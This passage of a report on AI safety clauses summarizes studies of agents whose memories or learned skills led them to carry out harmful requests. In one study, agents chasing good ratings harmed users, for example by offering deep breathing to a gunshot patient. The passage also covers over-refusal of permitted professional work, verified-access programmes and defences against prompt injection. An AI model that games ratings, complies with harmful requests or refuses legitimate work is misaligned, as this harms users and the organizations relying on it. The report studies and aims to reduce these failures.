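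The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and feedback, and gave them to seven models. In one medical case, the agent copied what had earned good ratings, reassuring a patient with a gunshot wound and suggesting deep breathing. Across the models, the average rate of actions that harmed the user or the organization was 71.8%. None of the models acted this way without the histories. Because the researchers wrote the histories to include a tempting shortcut, the rate is a poor guide to how often this would happen in a hospital.

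#### Benign experience and refusal experience

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested whether harmless experience alone reduces safety in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (April 2026). Without changing the models' weights, they gave seven models a memory of lessons from permitted tasks on the web or in a simulated household, and added the three most relevant lessons to each new request. They reported that when the memory was fixed in advance, every model carried out a larger share of harmful requests on all three safety tests.

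They also let five of the models build up memory while working. As a control, much like the neutral sentence in a clause experiment, they left out the lessons and lengthened the system instructions by the same amount with text that added nothing new. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests carried out.

| Model | Web: no memory | Web: memory | Web: longer instructions | Household: no memory | Household: memory | Household: longer instructions |
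|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 | 21.2 | 27.9 | 23.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17.0 | 22.0 | 17.0 | 30.1 | 36.8 | 26.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 | 64.0 | 49.0 | 24.5 | 32.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 | 51.0 | 41.0 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 79.0 | 68.0 | 15.6 | 24.5 | 16.0 |

The memory raised the rate in all ten comparisons, while the longer instructions changed it little, so the content of the lessons caused most of the increase. Claude's 5-point rise on the web test could be chance, because the test has only 100 harmful tasks, but chance is unlikely to explain such consistent increases across models.

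Zhao and colleagues examined cases where a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of these memories described how to carry out a task, such as finding an object, picking it up and putting it somewhere. Advice that helped the agent complete permitted tasks also made it more willing to complete harmful ones. Retrieving more memories at a time strengthened the effect. GEPA's rewritten prompts also consist largely of detailed instructions for completing tasks, so an optimized prompt could weaken refusals even if it kept the safety clause, though nobody has tested this.

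Zhao and colleagues also mixed 50 harmful tasks into the agents' experience and controlled what the agents remembered about them. In all four models, safety declined further when the memories showed the agent carrying out harmful tasks. When the memories showed refusals, harmful actions rose much less, but success on permitted tasks fell. The paper plots these results without exact figures and attributes the lower success to over-refusal, though it could have other causes. Memories of refusals thus had much the same effect as a safety clause in other tests, and an optimizer that scored only permitted tasks would tend to discard them.

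#### A harder test of benign experience

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, found less harm from benign experience alone, but they measured a different outcome. They tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods, all running on MiniMax-M2.7. Each agent worked through malicious and permitted tasks in turn and saved its methods as skills. It then started a new session with only permitted tasks. Learning improved performance on permitted tasks in 15 combinations and increased the completion of malicious tasks in 17. In 15 combinations, the agent caused harm in the new session by reusing what it had saved.

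When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with permitted ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. This is compatible with the results of Zhao and colleagues, who tested how agents responded to harmful requests. Mao and colleagues counted harm during harmless requests, which ordinary experience is less likely to cause. A few combinations may also be much weaker than the average. In two that Mao and colleagues examined more closely, harm averaged 16.0% without any malicious experience.

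Mao and colleagues also compared ways of managing the saved skills, using two learning methods on one agent. One version reviewed the skills using only information about their usefulness, and another also considered risk.

| Management of skills | Permitted tasks completed in the new session | Tasks with harm in the new session |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 21.3% |
| Usefulness only | 72.0% | 8.0% |
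| Usefulness and risk | 40.7% | 4.0% |

Selecting only for usefulness reduced harm here, perhaps because unsafe steps often didn't help with permitted tasks. The usefulness-only version still led to twice as much harm as the version that considered risk, but it completed far more work. A firm that ranked the three versions by completed tasks would choose the usefulness-only version and put the safest one last.

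## How to keep a clause and lower its cost

A firm that keeps a clause can still reduce how much it hurts performance on professional tasks. The right change depends on what causes the refusals, since rewording a clause won't prevent refusals that come from the model's training or from a filter.

### Find which layer refuses

Whoever runs the assistant can collect ten or twenty permitted tasks that failed recently and run each one several times with the clause and several times without it. If the model refuses only with the clause, the wording is the problem. If it refuses either way, the reply often shows why. A trained refusal usually reads like an ordinary answer, while a filter tends to produce a fixed notice, an error code or a switch to another model.

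AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes asking Claude Code about a worm that targets Claude Code and getting a policy-violation message that linked to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. This was a typical filter notice, so rewording a system prompt would probably not have helped.

This check takes an afternoon, but the signs can be ambiguous, as they were in the Hugging Face case. Twenty tasks are also far too few to measure how much the clause lowers performance.

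If a filter is responsible, a newer model may already have a looser one. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users can search for software vulnerabilities with that version, but its filter still sends penetration testing and exploit requests to Opus models. So upgrading could solve the problem for a team that reviews code, but not for a penetration tester. If training is responsible, the firm has to try a different model.

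### Write the clause for its setting

Many clauses cost more than they need to because they were written for the general public. A chemical plant might use the sentence "Refuse questions about toxic gases", which stops a technician from finding out what to keep apart in a storeroom. The plant could replace it with this:

"You assist staff at a chemical plant. Help them store, handle and dispose of hazardous substances, and explain which ones react dangerously. If someone asks for help making or releasing a toxic gas, decline and refer them to the safety officer."

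Unlike the malware reminder in Claude Code, the new version names the setting, lists the permitted work and puts the condition before the ban. Precise wording matters more with models that follow instructions literally, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* advises users to revise their prompts for Opus 4.7.

Anthropic's biology filter is an encouraging example of describing permitted uses. The filter's training data is based on a written set of rules, which Anthropic rewrote in the summer of 2026 to "carve out benign uses in detail" before retraining the filter. Biology blocks fell sharply, and Anthropic says the filter still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. Rewriting a clause may help less, because a firm can't retrain the model to follow it. More detailed instructions also made models more likely to refuse in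 Gupta and Tanwisuth's tests, so the firm should test the longer clause against the old one.

The main risk is a wrong description of the setting. If members of the public can reach the plant's assistant, the new clause instructs the model to treat them as trained staff. A login page can prevent this, and a hospital that serves both nurses and patients can give each group its own assistant and prompt. Describing the work is safer than vouching for the user, since stated authorization was followed by more refusals in 2024 models.

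### Replace topic bans with criteria

In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), most of whom worked at the AI security company Irregular, propose rating a request's technical content on five criteria instead of banning topics. They gave three leading models two requests for the same actions with different introductions, and all three models refused one and carried out the other. The criteria ignore the user's stated purpose because anyone can change an introduction.

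One example is a harmless request about DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. The user asks the model to review a DNS configuration and suggest safer settings if they won't slow the system much. If they will, the user wants a report on the trade-offs instead.

| Criterion | What it measures | Rating of the DNS request |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would carry out | None or almost none |
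| Offensive risk | The harm that could follow if the user were an attacker | Medium |
| Technical complexity | The expertise the answer demonstrates | Practitioner, about 3 to 10 years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve the user's security | Significant |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often legitimate users make such requests | Quite uncommon |

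Linder and colleagues applied three example policies to these ratings. The strictest accepts a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate, so it refuses the DNS request, whose risk is rated medium. The other two use all five criteria and accept it. The paper doesn't explain the medium rating, but bad DNS settings can take a company's website and email offline. A policy that refuses because of that possibility alone blocks useful work for much the same reason as a topic ban does.

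The other criteria help separate requests with the same risk. A request to stop a monitoring system from raising alerts about certain network addresses matches the DNS request on risk, complexity and frequency, but it contributes slightly more to an attack and has only a moderate defensive benefit. The middle policy refuses it and accepts the DNS request.

A firm could put the criteria in the clause and let the model apply them. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a summary of the paper, reduces each criterion to a rating of low, moderate or high, which would keep such a clause short. But Linder and colleagues did not test whether models refuse more accurately when they follow the criteria. It is probably safer for the firm's own experts to rate its common requests in advance and base the clause on those ratings. They would then have a record of why they permitted each kind of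 work.

The ratings depend on judgement. The experts disagreed about how much skill some tasks required, and the paper calls frequency labels "highly subjective". Attackers can also split an attack into requests that each look minor, as they did in GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. A clause that has requests rated one at a time will miss this, so the firm also needs to monitor whole conversations.

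Linder and colleagues suggest a further distinction between helping with a task and carrying it out. An agent could draft the new DNS settings and leave a person to apply them. This keeps most of the benefit and limits the damage from a mistake, but adds some delay. The criteria are specific to cybersecurity, so a hospital would have to replace defensive benefit with something like benefit to the patient.

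### Apply for verified access

Verified access is worth applying for when a provider's filter blocks allowed work. It doesn't change the firm's own system prompt, so a newly approved team may still get refusals until it edits the safety clause in that prompt.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 2026.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
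|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organizations that do security work | Organizations whose testers mainly simulate attacks | Organizations that test systems such as power grids |
| What Anthropic permits | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Penetration testing, developing exploits and attack tools | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques |
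| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |

Hugging Face was doing incident response when safeguards blocked its staff, and that work now falls under Defense Access. A testing firm needs a recognized accreditation or similar proof to get Red Team Access, but a small firm can instead provide evidence such as certified testers and a recent report. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. In all three tiers, it prohibits denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, extortion, physical damage, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

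Anthropic generally requires approved organizations to let it retain their data so that it can check for misuse. It may turn down organizations whose main business isn't defence or whose identity it can't confirm, and it is more cautious with those that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Helton compares the programme to the identity checks that banks make before opening an account. This is a good argument for verified access, because a provider that knows its users' identities can relax a filter without giving the same tools to anonymous attackers.

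OpenAI launched a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals, and now calls it Daybreak Trusted Access. The Blue tier is open to individuals and organizations for work such as malware analysis and incident response. The Red tier is for approved businesses that carry out security assessments, which can also use specialized cyber models. According to SecurityBrief UK, OpenAI trained one of these models to be more permissive on security requests, so they may reduce trained refusals as well as filter blocks.

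Neither programme helps much with an assistant that a firm offers to the public. By default, Anthropic's approval covers only work on the organization's own systems, so a penetration testing firm needs separate approval to work for clients. As of early December 2026, Anthropic was not accepting applications for products that let customers prompt the model. OpenAI bars approved organizations from using Daybreak in customer-facing products. A firm with a public assistant therefore has to rely on its choice of model and the wording of its clause.

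#### Blocks after approval

The inconsistent answers that some approved users reported in July may have come from the models, but account settings can produce the same pattern:

- **Access is off.** OpenAI's approval has no effect until an administrator enables it and the user or software turns it on for the request. In OpenAI's Codex app, the switch is off by default.
- **The team has too many users.** If an organization exceeds its limit for Red Team or Specialized Access in Claude Console, every workspace loses access until it removes the extra users. Every administrator counts towards the limit.
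- **The model has changed.** By late November, Blue access reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.2 Sol, so an upgrade could bring refusals back.
- **The task is outside the approved scope.** Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an approval email, limits access to the uses the applicant described. A team that described only incident response could meet blocks when it began to test exploits.

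Anthropic's user limits began with the October tiers, so they can't explain the July complaints. When a permitted task still fails after approval, OpenAI asks for the exact message, the model, the time and the request ID, so the team should record these details for every failure. Neither company appears to have published refusal rates for approved users, so it is hard to predict how much an application will help.

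#### Life scientists

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, gives professionals access to models with safeguards suited to research and development. Anthropic had enrolled the first participants when it launched Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, and only US organizations could use that model at the time. For users without this access, Fable 5.1 sends questions about life sciences research to an Opus model.

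OpenAI's equivalent is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says OpenAI considers applicants' biosafety and security controls, and that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Both programmes are for life scientists, so a chemist who develops paints or fuels may not qualify. A hospital pharmacist may not need to apply, because Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter partly to allow more clinical work.

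### Protect the clause from an optimizer

A firm that uses a prompt optimizer can protect a clause in three ways.

#### Lock the clause

The firm can give the optimizer every part of the prompt except the clause and add the clause back before each test run. If the clause is missing during testing, the optimizer will tune the rest of the prompt to work without it.

Locking the clause guarantees that its wording stays the same, and it needs no should-refuse set. But the optimizer can still write instructions that work against the clause, such as "Always give a complete answer." Lessons from ordinary tasks had a similar effect on the agents that Zhao and colleagues tested. Locking also preserves any flaws in the wording, so the firm should revise the clause first.

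#### Veto versions that fail the should-refuse set

The firm can run each new version of the prompt on the should-refuse set and reject any that leads the model to answer too many of those requests, whatever its score on permitted tasks. This catches versions that delete the clause or add instructions that weaken it.

The difficulty is choosing the limit. Suppose the should-refuse set has 50 requests and the firm rejects any version that answers even one. A good version that refuses 98% of them would fail 64% of the time, because 0.98⁵⁰ is only 0.36. A poor version that refuses 90% would pass only 0.5% of the time, but if the optimizer tried 30 such versions, there would be a 14% chance that at least one passed. A larger set would let the firm reduce both errors, and the firm should check the final prompt on requests the optimizer has never used.

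A veto also doesn't reward improving refusals beyond the limit, and it has no effect on over-refusal, which the permitted tasks in the score have to discourage.

#### Put should-refuse tasks in the score

The optimizer gets a higher score by keeping the clause if the share of should-refuse tasks is above the break-even share, c ÷ (c + g), where c is the clause cost and g is the rise in correct refusals. Suppose the clause adds 16 points of correct refusals, about as much as Claude Code's instructions added for Opus 4.6. If it also makes the model refuse an additional 5% of permitted tasks, and the model solves 70% of the tasks it attempts, the clause cost is 0.05 × 70 = 3.5 points. The break-even share is then 3.5 ÷ 19.5, or about 18%.

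| Extra refusals of permitted tasks | Clause cost | Break-even share | Should-refuse tasks needed beside 500 permitted ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 points | 4% | 22 |
| 5% | 3.5 points | 18% | 110 |
| 10% | 7.0 points | 30% | 219 |

At the break-even share, the versions with and without the clause have the same expected score, so chance decides which one the optimizer keeps, and the firm needs a share above break-even. If the clause raises correct refusals from 80% to 96% and lowers the score on professional tasks by 3.5 points, doubling the 110 should-refuse tasks to 220 gives the version with the clause about an 86% chance of scoring higher. A firm with only 50 such tasks can get the same expected balance by counting each one 4.4 times, though the result will be noisier.

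The calculation gives a correct refusal the same value as a completed task. That may be reasonable for a mildly harmful request, but helping with an attack on a hospital is much worse than failing to summarize a document. The firm can give serious cases more weight, as in triage, where the score depends on how bad a missed emergency is.

This approach lets the optimizer improve the clause's wording, which locking prevents. It can also make the prompt refuse too much, since agents that learned from refusals completed fewer permitted tasks. The score should therefore include permitted tasks that resemble the harmful ones.

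For most firms, a locked clause and a veto on the final prompt are probably the best starting point because they need the fewest test requests. A firm with several hundred should-refuse tasks can keep a veto for the most serious harms and let the optimizer edit the clause.

### SafeEvolve

*SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, September 2026) improves a safety prompt and a library of safety skills for agents that use tools. It combines a veto with a score that includes tasks the agent should refuse. At each step, a language model proposes a limited edit to either the prompt or the skills, leaving everything else unchanged. The old and new versions then run on the same tasks.

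Agents earn points for completing ordinary tasks and for safely handling malicious requests. On tasks where an attacker has hidden instructions in a webpage or file, they earn points for doing the user's task and ignoring the attacker. SafeEvolve keeps an edit only if it raises the average score by a set margin and passes a veto, which rejects versions that let new attacks succeed, give more help with malicious requests or do much worse on ordinary tasks.

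The model that proposes edits to the safety prompt is also told to "Preserve benign task completion whenever the request is allowed" and to avoid broad refusals. The researchers did not test this rule separately, so its effect is unknown.

SafeEvolve was tested on two small open models. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-4B on AgentHarm, a test that includes both harmful requests that take several steps and harmless tasks. The last row adds further training of the model itself.

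| Version | Harmful requests refused | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 29.0% | 83.1 |
| Improved safety prompt | 48.9% | 83.9 |
| Improved safety skills | 77.0% | 77.5 |
| Skills and further training | 83.8% | 71.3 |

The improved prompt raised refusals by about 20 points with no loss on harmless tasks. This is the most relevant result for a firm that wants to keep a clause, because only the prompt changed. The skills prevented more harm but lowered the score on harmless tasks by 5.6 points, and further training brought the total loss to 11.8 points. These losses don't fit the paper's claim that SafeEvolve strengthens safety "without sacrificing capability".

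The last step, further training, raised refusals by 6.9 points and lowered the score on harmless tasks by 6.2 points. By the break-even formula, it would raise a combined score only if should-refuse tasks made up more than about 47% of that score.

The full method instead raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score on harmless tasks from 43.6 to 63.4, so a loss is not inevitable. But the improved prompt alone cut the share of ordinary tasks the model completed on AgentDyn, another agent test, from 20.0% to 11.7%.

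SafeEvolve also provides some support for fitting cautions to the setting. With only general safety skills, Qwen3.5-4B refused 65.7% of harmful requests and completed 56.2% of ordinary tasks on AgentDojo, a test in which attackers try to mislead the agent. With skills matched to each task as well, it refused 77.0% and completed 60.7%, though the second difference is small.

Accepted edits mostly reduced failures such as the agent stopping as soon as it noticed an attack. They also slightly increased the number of safe but unfinished answers, which a firm would miss if it counted only refusals.

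The researchers tested the method on small models doing general agent tasks, and nobody has tried it on a hospital's or security firm's prompt. When they moved the prompt and skills unchanged to a larger model, that model became safer but sometimes completed fewer tasks under attack. A firm that changes models should therefore repeat its tests even if the clause stays the same.
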